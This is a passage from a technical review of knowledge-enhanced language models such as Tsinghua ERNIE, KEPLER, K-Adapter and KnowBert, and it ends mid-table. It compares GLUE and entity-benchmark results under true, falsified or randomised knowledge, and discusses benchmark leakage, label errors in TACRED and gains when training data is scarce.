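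FewRel is also the one test where Tsinghua ERNIE's ordinary entity vectors had already beaten random ones, by 87.87 to 85.62. Fu and colleagues put that result in an appendix and call it "risky", because FewRel takes its relations from Wikidata and the vectors may reveal the answers. The entity types they use as a remedy may have the same problem, since these also come from Wikidata, and knowing that a sentence links a person to a city already narrows the possible relations. Concept triples didn't beat the vectors on FewRel.

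The random triples also complicate the noise explanation. With them, BERT scored 1.5 points below its copied baseline on FewRel, whereas a useful regulariser should have raised the score. Wrong text in the input may be harder to ignore than a wrong vector in a middle layer. In the same group's test of ChatGPT on 50 TACRED items, the model answered 46 correctly with concept triples and 44 without them.

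### Training on false facts

Replacing knowledge at fine-tuning cannot undo what a model learned earlier, so Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter*, falsified the knowledge before pretraining. They replaced people, places and organisations either with others of the same type, turning "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" into "Bill Gates is the CEO of Apple", or with entities of a different type, turning it into "Microsoft is the CEO of Apple".

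They pretrained three models on true and false versions:

- BERT-base, trained from scratch on 14.5 million Wikipedia paragraphs, 93% of which contained a swap in the false version.
- Tsinghua ERNIE, with the wrong entity vectors in 91% of its training examples.
- K-Adapter, which adds trainable layers to a frozen RoBERTa and learns to name the relation between two entities in a sentence. Here the swaps affected 84% of the examples.

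BERT did learn the false facts. On LAMA, which tests a model by hiding a word in a true statement, its score fell from 28.18 to 11.62 with same-type swaps and to 10.34 with cross-type swaps. A BERT trained on the false text completed "Lorde was born in" with "Disney", the answer in its altered Wikipedia. Tsinghua ERNIE's score fell only from 29.21 to about 25.5, presumably because it starts from a BERT already trained on the true Wikipedia.

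On GLUE, almost nothing happened. The table gives each model's development score with true facts, averaged over five seeds, and then the change with same-type swaps and with cross-type swaps:

| Task | BERT, true facts | Change with swaps | Tsinghua ERNIE, true facts | Change with swaps | K-Adapter, true facts | Change with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 54.29 | −1.65 / +0.38 | 57.46 | −1.96 / −1.90 | 62.87 | +1.71 / +2.85 |
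| SST-2 | 91.58 | +0.16 / +0.39 | 91.42 | +0.40 / +0.50 | 95.99 | −0.03 / +0.25 |
| MRPC | 88.70 | −0.83 / 0.00 | 86.17 | +1.56 / +0.85 | 90.34 | +0.78 / +0.35 |
| STS-B | 85.74 | −0.02 / −0.07 | 88.86 | −0.56 / −0.42 | 92.01 | −0.20 / −0.40 |
| QQP | 88.48 | −0.11 / −0.19 | 89.14 | −0.06 / +0.06 | 90.67 | +0.01 / +0.04 |
| MNLI | 83.84 | −0.06 / −0.09 | 84.24 | −0.20 / −0.20 | 89.91 | −0.03 / 0.00 |
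| QNLI | 90.16 | −0.10 / −0.60 | 90.28 | −0.10 / −0.08 | 93.97 | +0.34 / +0.60 |
| RTE | 59.28 | +1.08 / −0.44 | 66.34 | −0.40 / +0.64 | 82.82 | +2.02 / +2.88 |
| Average | 80.26 | −0.19 / −0.08 | 81.74 | −0.17 / −0.07 | 87.31 | +0.59 / +0.83 |

BERT's average score falls by at most 0.2 points when nearly every paragraph it learned from is false, and MNLI scores stay within 0.2 points for all three models. K-Adapter does slightly better with false facts than with true ones. On RTE, cross-type swaps raised K-Adapter's score by 2.9 points, or eight answers, the same as KEPLER's published lead over its control. Learning false facts such as "Microsoft runs Apple" does not plausibly explain K-Adapter's gain, so RTE gains of this size need an explanation other than knowledge, most obviously chance.

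The text's form seems to matter far more than its truth. The descriptions-only version of KEPLER scored 7.6 points below its control on CoLA, even though the descriptions were factually correct. The falsified Wikipedia swaps names but keeps the original grammar, variety and all other words, and BERT's CoLA score changed by −1.7 and +0.4 points.

Cao and colleagues also ran 28 comparisons on other tests, including name recognition, relation extraction, fact checking and question answering. Counting the six GLUE averages, only two of the 34 differences are statistically significant, both for Tsinghua ERNIE on FewRel. Some of the ties are weaker evidence than they appear. In the question-answering and fact-checking tests, for example, the model received the document containing the answer, so it did not need to remember anything.

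The published examples suggest that each entity is always replaced by the same other entity, so that Cicero always becomes Lorde and Rome always becomes Disney. A Wikipedia altered this way is wrong but consistent, and with same-type swaps a model can still learn from it that people have birthplaces and companies have chief executives. The experiment therefore tests whether the facts need to be true. Testing whether training on entities helps would also require GLUE scores for plain BERT and RoBERTa under the same recipe, which the table lacks. With five seeds, the data are also consistent with same-type swaps lowering BERT's GLUE average by up to about 0.8 points.

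### Tests that share a source with the knowledge

On FewRel, same-type swaps cut Tsinghua ERNIE's score from 88.41 to 86.88, and cross-type swaps to 85.15. With TransE vectors, the tail minus the head is roughly the relation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, France minus Paris is (0, 2), the vector for "capital of". FewRel's labels are Wikidata relations, so a classifier can get much of the answer from the two entity vectors without using the sentence.

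Cao and colleagues gave a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training examples, only the entity vectors of each pair. It scored 69.67 without any of the text. Swapping in entities of the same type lowered the score to 42.10, and swapping in entities of a different type lowered it to 17.71. Tsinghua ERNIE's score fell far less, since it also uses the sentence.

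Commonsense tests show the same pattern. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two question-answering models that combine BERT-base with a network that reads paths in ConceptNet. They then froze the models and corrupted the whole graph by swapping relations, replacing them with implausible ones, rewiring links to random concepts or deleting all but ten links. The table gives the accuracy of one of these models, MHGRN, averaged over three runs.

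| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.41 | 62.00 |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced | 52.22 | 67.60 |
| Links rewired | 52.22 | 67.00 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 |
| Random entity and relation vectors | 54.03 | 64.85 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the graph seems to add six points, but the model keeps 5.6 of them after losing nearly all of the graph. The model may have learned something from training with the graph, but it did not need the facts at test time. On CommonsenseQA, any of these corruptions removes the whole gain. That test's questions were written from ConceptNet's own concepts and relations, much as FewRel's labels come from Wikidata.

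Raman and colleagues also trained a program to replace relations so that the graph made as little sense as possible while accuracy stayed high. With that graph, MHGRN scored 55.52 on CommonsenseQA and kept over half of its gain, even though the graph contained links such as "print" does not desire "handwritten". This is weaker evidence against the role of knowledge than the random corruptions, because the program was trained to keep accuracy high and could encode useful signals in meaningless labels.

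Correct facts matter a great deal when they contain the answer. In tests described in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024), chat models answered questions from triples in the prompt, and randomly replacing entries lowered their scores more than deleting them.

### Which facts a model absorbs

Random knowledge may perform as well as aligned knowledge because the models learned little of either. In *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) tried to trace which individual facts Tsinghua ERNIE and K-Adapter had learned from the added knowledge.

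They compare each entity's vector before injection (x) with its vector afterwards (h). They treat knowledge as the mutual information between these vectors and the entity's neighbourhood in the graph, so injection succeeds to the extent that h contains more information about the neighbours than x did. Reversible functions preserve information, so if reversible steps plus a single step that mixes in the neighbours' vectors can imitate the change from x to h, all the new information must have entered through the mixing step. The weights in that step show which neighbours it came from.

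Their probe, the Graph Convolution Simulator, has this form. Its mixing step is

new vector of i = σ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ )

where the sum covers entity i and its neighbours, W is a learned matrix, and the weights aᵢⱼ come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. Hou and colleagues train the probe so that its output reveals as much as possible about h. They count a triple as absorbed if the neighbour's weight exceeds 0.1. A weight below 0.1 on the entity itself counts as forgetting.

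K-Adapter absorbed 28.9% of its triples by this measure. The share was 58.9% for links between two entities that have no other links, and 24.0% for links between well-connected ones. Fewer than 0.01% of dates of birth or death passed the threshold. For Tsinghua ERNIE, which takes in one vector per entity, about 68% of entities counted as absorbed (62% in another table in the paper).

The threshold explains part of this. Because the weights add up to 1, at most nine neighbours of any entity can exceed 0.1. A country with thousands of links can therefore never have more than nine absorbed facts, however much the model has learned about it, which lowers the figures for well-connected entities. The cut-off also decides close cases, counting Adam Smith's birth in Kirkcaldy (0.108) as absorbed but not the Mauna Kea Observatory's location in Hawaii (0.060). The probe also ignores relation labels,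 so it can detect that two entities moved closer together but not whether the model has learned how they are related.

Hou and colleagues checked the probe by retraining K-Adapter only on sentences about the absorbed facts, a tenth of the original corpus. It scored 75.95 on Open Entity, against 75.94 with the full corpus, and 76.59 on FIGER, another test of entity types, against 76.69. They take this as a sign that the probe identifies the facts that matter. However, Cao and colleagues' K-Adapter scored 76.05 on Open Entity both with true facts and with false ones made by swapping in entities of the same type. If false facts don't change the score, it is weak evidence about which true facts to keep. A better check is that dropping the absorbed facts lowered the FIGER score more than dropping the others did.

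Across K-Adapter's triples, the number of matching sentences had almost no correlation with the probe's weight (−0.0055), although one would expect a model to absorb a fact more readily after seeing it in more sentences. Hou and colleagues conclude that a larger corpus alone may not improve knowledge injection, but they compared facts within a single training run and did not train the same model on a larger corpus. The cap on weights could also hide a real relationship if frequently mentioned facts tend to belong to well-connected entities.

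Direct tests of recall can also mislead, because a model can learn which answers are common for a type of question and look as though it has learned about particular entities. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) reports on writing facts into a model's memory and then testing 50 control items. In one setup, the model answered about 34 of the 50 with the target of another written fact that had the same relation. The answers assigned to the controls also became more likely.

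### Injecting less

Leaving out some injected facts might help if most of them are redundant or ignored. *Drop Redundant, Shrink Irrelevant* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) grouped test items by how often their entities occur in Wikipedia. Tsinghua ERNIE and KnowBert sometimes did slightly worse than BERT on items with frequent entities, which BERT had presumably learned about from text.

Their method, selective injection, gives each linked entity a score that determines how likely it is to enter the model:

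score(e) = [1 if e occurs in fewer than 100 documents] + 0.5 × n(e)

Here n(e) is the number of other entities in the text within six links of e in the graph, with values below 5 set to 5 and values above 20 set to 20. A rare entity with no such neighbours scores 3.5 and a common one scores 2.5, but a common entity with 12 neighbours scores 6. So the score depends mostly on how well an entity fits the rest of the text, and rarity matters less than one would expect from the argument about redundancy.

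A second component, spectral regularisation, acts during fine-tuning. It finds the direction in which the vectors for a batch of examples vary least and adds a small penalty on that variation, on the theory that directions with little variation carry irrelevant knowledge.

These are the GLUE development scores for a Tsinghua ERNIE that the team rebuilt on RoBERTa:

| Model | CoLA | STS-B | RTE | GLUE average |
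|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 63.6 | 91.2 | 78.7 | 86.4 |
| ERNIE on RoBERTa | 62.1 | 89.1 | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| With selective injection | 62.2 | 90.0 | 75.6 | 85.4 |
| With both components | 63.3 | 90.6 | 76.5 | 86.0 |

The full method recovers 1.5 of the 1.9 points lost to injection, and more than half of the recovery comes from RTE. Its average is still 0.4 points below RoBERTa's, although it is slightly ahead on QQP (92.0 against 91.9) and MRPC (90.5 against 90.2). Selection therefore undoes most of the harm on GLUE overall but adds no benefit. The study doesn't include a version that drops the same number of entities at random, which might have done equally well, since a model that receives less of something harmful should move back towards its baseline whichever part is missing.

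The method did outperform RoBERTa on entity tests. On TACRED, the model scored 70.09 with injection alone, below RoBERTa's 71.25, but 72.65 with both components.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues also replaced growing shares of the entities with ones of a different type, and scores for both Tsinghua ERNIE and KnowBert fell steadily as the share rose. This conflicts with the ties that Fu and colleagues found. The timing of the swap doesn't reconcile the two results. A model can learn to ignore random entities only if they appear during fine-tuning, but the test-time swap by Fu and colleagues still left over 99.6% of TACRED answers unchanged. The two studies also used different code and different starting models (the 2021 team built both of its models on RoBERTa), so the conflict will remain unresolved until someone runs both protocols on the same models.

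People can select facts better than a formula can. *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Bhana and van Zyl, 2022) adapts K-BERT to English, with Wikidata as its source, and compares facts selected automatically with facts selected by hand on a GLUE task. Each score is the average over ten random seeds.

| Model | STS-B test (Spearman) | AG News test (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.73 | 94.60 |
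| English K-BERT, automatic choice | 85.66 | 94.65 |
| English K-BERT, choice by hand | 85.65 | 95.24 |

On STS-B, even hand-picked facts made no difference, and neither did removing aliases, categories or descriptions from the injected material. Every variant scored within 0.1 points of BERT. Poor entity linking therefore doesn't explain the lack of improvement on this task. Judging how similar two everyday sentences are seldom depends on who or what a name refers to.

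AG News is a benchmark for classifying news articles as world, sport, business, or science and technology. With the hand-picked facts, the model classified about 49 more of the 7,600 test articles correctly, a difference more than twice the largest standard deviation between seeds. But the people choosing the facts also worked on the test articles, and they aimed to add whatever would help with the task. Their example is adding "football club" to a mention of Manchester United, which comes close to writing the label "sport" into the article.

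## Why knowledge-centric benchmarks gain

Injected knowledge helps most on tests whose answers depend on facts missing from the text. A model can tell from a film review whether the critic liked the film, but the sentence "Bob Dylan wrote Chronicles: Volume One" doesn't show whether he wrote a song or a book, so the model needs to know that already. This partly explains why injected knowledge helps more on entity tests than on GLUE. But some of the gains on entity tests come from hints in the names or from overlap between the test and the database, and the gains shrink against stronger baselines.

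### One item from each test

The table shows an example item for each of the usual knowledge-centric benchmarks beside one for SST-2. The FewRel, TACRED and LAMA items are real, and the FIGER item adapts an illustration by Zhang and colleagues. The other three are made up in the style of their benchmarks.

| Test | What the model decides | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGER | Which of 113 detailed types fit a marked name | "**Bob Dylan** wrote Blowin' in the Wind in 1962" | songwriter |
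| Open Entity | Which of a few broad types fit a marked phrase | "**The committee** met on Tuesday" | organisation |
| FewRel | Which of 80 relations connects two marked names | "MGM's classic **World War II** drama '**Battleground**' (1949)" | main topic of the work |
| TACRED | Which of 41 relations connects two marked phrases, if any | "**she** was born in **Washington** state" | state of birth |
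| LAMA | Which word fills the blank in a factual statement | "The native language of Jean Marais is ___." | French |
| CommonsenseQA | Which of five answers fits an everyday question | "What would you use to cut bread?" Knife, spoon, oven, plate or napkin | knife |
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat." | negative |

LAMA involves no fine-tuning, so the model must fill in blanks using what it learned in pretraining. FIGER has 2 million training items with automatic labels, many of them wrong, and 563 test items labelled by people.

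### The published gains

Zhang and colleagues reported these results for Tsinghua ERNIE:

| Test | BERT | Tsinghua ERNIE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGER, strict accuracy | 52.04 | 57.19 | 5.2 |
| FIGER, micro F1 | 71.63 | 73.39 | 1.8 |
| Open Entity, F1 | 73.56 | 75.56 | 2.0 |
| FewRel, F1 | 84.89 | 88.32 | 3.4 |
| TACRED, F1 | 66.00 | 67.97 | 2.0 |

Strict accuracy counts an answer as correct only if its whole set of types matches the human label. On FIGER, the model with the graph got 29 more of the 563 items right than BERT did. If exactly one of the two models was right on 121 items, a lead this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, before counting variation between seeds. Zhang and colleagues think the graph kept their model from fitting FIGER's wrong training labels. BERT without the graph scored below the 55.60 of an older model with no pretraining, which fits this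 explanation.

The FewRel gain is the most solid. Each relation has 200 test sentences, so the average recall Zhang and colleagues report equals accuracy. Accuracy rose from 85.11% to 88.44%, or about 530 more correct answers out of 16,000.

KEPLER scored 72.0 on TACRED and 76.2 on Open Entity, compared with 70.2 and 74.3 for its control. Training on extra text had slightly lowered the control's scores, so KEPLER's lead over the original RoBERTa is smaller, at 1.3 points on TACRED and 0.8 on Open Entity. Wang and colleagues also tuned KEPLER on TACRED, which favours it on that test. On CommonsenseQA, the graph-reading model that Raman and colleagues tested gained about four points.

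### How much a fact can add

Let X be the text, Y the correct label and K the added knowledge. The most that K can contribute is

H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, K)

H(Y | X) is again the uncertainty that remains about the label for a reader who has only the text, and H(Y | X, K) is the uncertainty for a reader who also has K. For one item, the uncertainty in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible labels, and H is the average over all items. The difference H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, K) is always between 0 and H(Y | X), so knowledge can add little where the text already determines the label.

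Zhang and colleagues point out that "Bob Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind" and "Bob Dylan wrote Chronicles: Volume One" have the same form to a model that recognises neither title. If half of such sentences concern songs, the model's uncertainty about whether Dylan composed a song or authored a book is one bit. The fact that "Blowin' in the Wind" is a song removes all of that uncertainty.

But BERT has read Wikipedia. Let F be the facts a model has already learned, so that the room left for K is

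H(Y | X, F) − H(Y | X, F, K)

If pretraining has led BERT to assign a 95% probability to "Blowin' in the Wind" being a song, an external fact confirming this can remove only 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Suppose BERT has learned nothing about a particular book, but the word "Volume" in the title leads it to assign an 80% probability to the title being a book. Then 0.72 bits remain, so the same kind of fact can remove more than twice as much uncertainty.

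For the review sentence "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat", a good model might be 99% sure of a negative label, which leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty. No fact about the director or the cast can add more information than that, and most would add none. By contrast, recognizing "the best science fiction since Plan 9 from Outer Space" as an insult requires knowing that film's reputation as one of the worst ever made. If one review in a hundred were like this, and the fact added a full bit each time, the average gain would be 0.01 bits per review.

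These entropies describe an ideal reader, who can ignore a useless fact, but a real network has to learn how to use the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested this on FewRel by removing parts of Tsinghua ERNIE. With the link-restoring objective in pretraining but no entity vectors in fine-tuning, the model scored 85.79, 0.9 above BERT. With the vectors but without the objective, it scored 85.62, 0.7 above BERT. Together they added 3.4 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains. So the vectors helped little unless the network had learned to use them in pretraining.

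Extra input can also hurt performance. FewRel 2.0 keeps the few-shot format of FewRel but takes its test sentences from biomedical papers, which Wikidata vectors describe poorly. In *A Simple but Effective Pluggable Entity Lookup Table for Pre-trained Language Models*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared several RoBERTa-based models on both versions. The scores below are accuracies when a model chooses among ten relations, given one example of each.

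| Model | Wikipedia sentences | Biomedical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 84.2 | 53.3 |
| Tsinghua ERNIE, rebuilt on RoBERTa | 87.7 | 51.2 |
| LUKE | 85.3 | 46.6 |
| PELT | 87.5 | 60.4 |

PELT, the paper's own method, needs no further pretraining. For each entity, it collects up to 256 sentences that mention it, hides the name, and adds up the vectors that the language model computes at the hidden position. It then rescales the sum to a fixed length and inserts the result in brackets after the name. For the biomedical test, it took the sentences from biomedical papers. Of the three enriched models in the table, only PELT beat RoBERTa on that test, and only PELT's added knowledge matched the domain.

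If pretraining has already taught a model the common facts, adding external knowledge should help most with rare entities. The evidence for this is mixed. On one part of LAMA, PELT added 3.8 points for entities with fewer than ten mentions in Wikipedia and 2.6 for those with at least 100. For KEPLER, Wang and colleagues hid all names in TACRED except those in one frequency band. The gain over the control was 0.6 points for the rarest fifth and between 0.1 and 0.4 for the others, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

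### Guessing from the look of a name

A name can hint at the answer to a factual question. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) lists BERT's answers about the native language of five French-speaking actors. BERT answered "French" for Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Albanian" for Orane Demazis, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane. It had apparently guessed from the sound of each name, and such guesses are often right on LAMA.

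To measure the effect, they removed two kinds of question from LAMA. The first kind, 12% of the questions, has the answer in the name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. To find the second kind, they asked BERT in which language, city or country "Jean" or "Marais" is a common name, and dropped the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model's first answer was right, averaged over relations.

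| Model | All questions | Without answers inside names | Also without revealing personal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Tsinghua ERNIE | 30.4 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| KnowBert | 31.7 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| E-BERT, name and entity vector | 36.2 | 32.6 | 31.1 |
| E-BERT, entity vector only | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

E-BERT leaves BERT unchanged. It takes entity vectors trained on Wikipedia's text and links and converts them into the form of BERT's input vectors, using a single matrix fitted on words that both vocabularies share.

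Tsinghua ERNIE's lead over BERT grows from 1.2 points on all questions to 4.5 on the hardest set. The formula predicts this, because facts can remove more uncertainty when the names provide fewer clues to the answer. The last column is somewhat unfair to BERT, since BERT's associations determined which questions to drop. But the middle column doesn't have this problem, and the lead there is already 3.2 points.

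LAMA scores are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary. KEPLER scored 24.6 on the largest set of factual questions and its control scored 23.2, yet plain BERT, which had no graph training, scored 31.1. Wang and colleagues think the different vocabularies of BERT and RoBERTa may explain BERT's higher score.

### Reading the sentence or recalling the names

Wang and colleagues ran another test on TACRED to see whether KEPLER had become better at reading or had stored more facts. In one version they masked the two names, so a model had to find the relation in the rest of the sentence. In the other they showed only the names, so a model had to rely on what it associated with them.

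| Model | Full input | Names masked | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (RoBERTa with extra text) | 70.2 | 54.0 | 46.8 |
| KEPLER, graph objective only | 62.0 | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| KEPLER | 72.0 | 54.8 | 48.9 |

KEPLER gained 2.1 points with names only and 0.8 with the names masked, so most of what it learned seems to concern the names. The version trained only on the graph kept its knowledge of names, staying level with the control on names alone, but it became worse at reading and lost nearly 14 points on sentences without names.

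A better score on names alone is not necessarily better recall of facts. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, gave BERT five versions of the TACRED input:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sentence with names | 68.3 |
| Sentence with each name replaced by its type | 68.6 |
| Sentence with names hidden | 57.0 |
| Names only | 46.6 |
| Types only | 27.7 |

Replacing names with their types, such as "Natalie Hagemo" with "person", did not hurt BERT's overall performance. This suggests that BERT mostly used a name to identify its type, which rules out many relations (a person cannot be a company's subsidiary). KEPLER's two-point gain when given only names could come from recognising types better or from recalling facts, and the test cannot distinguish between them. Running KEPLER and its control on sentences with types in place of names would help separate the two explanations.

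Names can also mislead models. When BERT saw the names in the "Washington" item in the table of examples, it wrongly answered "state of residence" because that is the only relation Washington occurs with in the training data. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, a 2020 review, reports that on some benchmarks models did better with only the names than with only the surrounding text.

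 This runs against intuition, as the 2020 review notes, since people work out a relation mainly from the text.

### Test answers inside the graph

FewRel shares its facts with Wikidata, so a model trained on Wikidata may already contain the answer. If it does, K contains Y in the formula, the remaining uncertainty is zero, and the leaked answer counts as the greatest possible gain.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues removed the facts behind their FewRel test set from the graph before pretraining. They could not do the same for the other models, and marked Tsinghua ERNIE and KnowBert as possibly having seen the answers. FewRel has 100 relations, but Zhang and colleagues used only 80, so facts about the other 20 may have stayed in their graph.

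Removing the exact fact from the graph may leave other clues to the answer. Without the triple that gives World War II as the main topic of "Battleground", the graph can still list the film as a war film, and its vector will lie near those of other war films. This fits the FewRel result of Cao and colleagues, whose classifier never saw the text.

The gain does not depend entirely on Wikidata, though. E-BERT's vectors come from Wikipedia, and it scored 88.38 on FewRel, level with Tsinghua ERNIE's 88.32. Even when the vectors replaced the names, it classified more sentences correctly than BERT (87.33% against 85.51%). But Wikipedia also supplied the test sentences, so some overlap remains. The dataset also gave E-BERT and ERNIE the correct entity for each name, so they faced no linking errors.

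### Wrong labels in TACRED

Crowd workers labelled TACRED, and many of their labels are wrong. For *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020), trained linguists rechecked the development and test sentences that at least half of 49 models got wrong. They changed about half of these labels. In one case, the crowd had labelled Havana as a man's home, though the sentence describes him only as under arrest at the city's airport. On the corrected test set, the average score of the 49 models rose from 62.1 to 70.1.

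Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, relabelled all of TACRED and judged 23.9% of the original labels wrong. They also merged relations that annotators could not tell apart, such as belonging to an organisation and being its subsidiary. Models scored 14.3 points higher on average on the new version, though part of the rise may come from an easier task. *Transformer Enhanced Relation Classification* (2025) also reports higher scores on both corrected versions than on the original.

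Errors on this scale make a two-point lead on the original labels hard to trust. Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, tested LUKE and plain RoBERTa-large on all three versions. The last row gives results with the type of each name added to the text.

| Model | Original TACRED | Corrected test labels | Fully relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, names marked | 70.7 | 81.2 | 90.5 |
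| LUKE | 72.7 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, names and types marked | 74.6 | 83.2 | 91.1 |

LUKE leads RoBERTa-large by 2.0 points on the original labels but trails it by 0.6 and then 0.2 points on the better labels. The benefit of adding types also shrinks, from 3.9 points to 0.6. Zhou and Chen suspect that the wrong labels are biased towards the types. This is plausible because the crowd workers chose from a list of relations that fitted the types of the two names, so even a wrong label usually fits those types.

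Alt and colleagues compared KnowBert with SpanBERT, which has no entity knowledge and replaces each name with its type. KnowBert led by 0.7 points on the original labels and 1.3 on the corrected ones. But when they gave more weight to the sentences that more of the 49 models had missed, SpanBERT led by 3.2 points (61.9 against 58.7). KnowBert's advantage was evidently on the easier sentences.

### Stronger baselines

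RoBERTa scores 4.7 points higher than BERT on TACRED, more than twice Tsinghua ERNIE's gain. Wang and colleagues rebuilt Tsinghua ERNIE and KnowBert on RoBERTa to see whether the methods still helped with a stronger base model.

| Model | TACRED | Open Entity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.0 | 73.6 |
| Tsinghua ERNIE on BERT | 68.0 | 75.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.7 | 75.4 |
| Tsinghua ERNIE on RoBERTa | 70.7 | 74.9 |
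| KnowBert on RoBERTa | 70.9 | 75.6 |
| KEPLER | 72.0 | 76.2 |

On RoBERTa, Tsinghua ERNIE's method adds nothing on TACRED and loses half a point on Open Entity, while KnowBert gains 0.2 points on each. RoBERTa was trained on about ten times as much text as the 13 GB used for KEPLER, so it may already contain much of the knowledge in the graph. KEPLER also had to reproduce both methods, so the rebuilt models may have worked less well for technical reasons.

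Small changes to the input also matter. On TACRED, Zhang and colleagues used a BERT that classified each sentence from the start marker's vector, and it scored 66.0. Zhou and Chen marked the two names and classified from those markers' vectors, which raised BERT-base to 68.4, slightly above Tsinghua ERNIE. Writing each name's type into the text raised it to 71.5. The types came with the dataset, so adding them required no extra pretraining or knowledge graph.

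Entity types also help explain KnowBert's published TACRED score of 71.5, because KnowBert took them as input. In the KEPLER paper's experiments, a version of KnowBert without entity types or WordNet scored 68.5, still 2.5 points above BERT.

In name recognition, a gain remains after controlling for extra training text. *LUKE* (2020) reports an F1 of 94.3 on CoNLL-2003, a test of finding names in news articles, compared with 92.5 for a RoBERTa model trained further on the same Wikipedia text. On SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer, LUKE led that control by only 0.3 points.

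### When labelled examples are few

The clearest remaining gains appear when the model has little training data. In *UNTER*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2023) pretrained BERT with an added decoder, a small network that had to write out knowledge about a marked name using little more than the name's vector. For "Stephen Curry", the decoder had to produce the start of his Wikipedia page and facts such as where he graduated. They then discarded the decoder, so the finished model is an ordinary BERT with different weights. They trained the control for the same number of steps on the same text, without the decoder.

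They fine-tuned both models on random fractions of the training data, with five seeds. Wiki80 also tests relations between entities, using 80 relations from Wikidata. Ye and colleagues removed the facts in its test set from the pretraining data.

| Test | Share of training data | Control | UNTER | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Entity | 10% | 49.1 | 63.4 | 14.3 |
| Open Entity | 100% | 74.2 | 74.9 | 0.7 |
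| Wiki80 | 1% | 46.2 | 58.2 | 12.0 |
| Wiki80 | 10% | 78.5 | 86.6 | 8.1 |
| Wiki80 | 100% | 90.9 | 92.1 | 1.2 |
| TACRED | 1% | 21.4 | 33.6 | 12.2 |
| TACRED | 10% | 57.4 | 59.7 | 2.3 |
| TACRED | 100% | 67.9 | 68.2 | 0.3 |

The gain falls from 12 points or more to about one as training examples increase. The scarcity explanation therefore holds on these entity tests, and the same experiment would test it on MNLI. One percent of TACRED is about 680 sentences, only about 130 of which express a relation, too few to teach a model what each relation looks like in text.

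However, the extra training may have helped partly because it resembled the benchmark tasks. To teach Wikidata facts, Ye and colleagues paired each fact with a Wikipedia sentence that mentions both of its entities, and trained the model to produce the relation and the second entity. This is close to the task in Wiki80 and TACRED. The version that learned only from Wikipedia pages, without such pairs, gained less on Wiki80 with 1% of the data (4.3 points), but it still gained 8.2 points on TACRED.

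In the same experiments, Tsinghua ERNIE tied with BERT on Open Entity (74.7 each) and TACRED (67.0 against 67.1) when trained on all the data, so the published gains of two points did not reappear. With 10% of Wiki80, it led BERT by 6.6 points.

The gains for larger models are less impressive than they look. UNTER raised RoBERTa-large from 65.4 to 71.8 when trained on the full TACRED training set, but Zhou and Chen got 70.7 from RoBERTa-large by marking the names and 74.6 by also adding their types.

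Recent controlled comparisons between a knowledge-enriched encoder and its plain version are hard to find for these tests. Newer work mostly deals with scarce data. *Bridging Generative and Discriminative Learning* (2025), for example, combines knowledge-guided pretraining with a few labelled sentences per relation on TACRED and its two corrected versions, and adds artificial sentences to the training set. Such results are weak evidence of how much knowledge helps a model that has tens of thousands of labelled examples.

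## The same question for generative models

Research on adding outside knowledge to language models now mostly uses generative models, which write text one token at a time and can answer a question without a classifier on top. One method is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and places them in the prompt. Another is further training, in which the developer continues pretraining the model on documents that contain the facts. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) explains that retrieval makes a system slower and more complex, whereas a model with the facts in its weights can answer directly. Two studies from 2023 used GLUE to test how further training affects general ability.

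### Entity descriptions in BART

*KILM* (Xu, Namazifar and colleagues, 2023) continued the pretraining of BART, an encoder-decoder model in which one network reads a text with gaps and another writes out the complete text. In each Wikipedia passage, a program picked a linked name and inserted the linked article's title and one-line description after it. The program then replaced the insertion with a single blank, which BART had to fill in. In a sentence about a comic book starring the Joker, for example, the missing text is "Joker (character)" and "Fictional character throughout the DC Universe". The comic book is also called "The Joker", so the model needs the rest of the sentence to choose the right description.

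The loss combines three parts:

L = (1 − α − β)L_copy + αL_infill + βL_know

L_copy is the loss on the visible text, L_infill is the loss on BART's ordinary gaps, and L_know is the loss on the descriptions. The weights α and β are the shares of the text that the two kinds of gap take up. Descriptions make up about 2.6% of a sequence, so nearly all of the loss comes from copying text and filling ordinary gaps. This protects what the model has already learned, as KEPLER's hidden-word loss does.

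These are the GLUE scores, averaged over three seeds:

| Task | BART-base | BART-base with KILM | BART-large | BART-large with KILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
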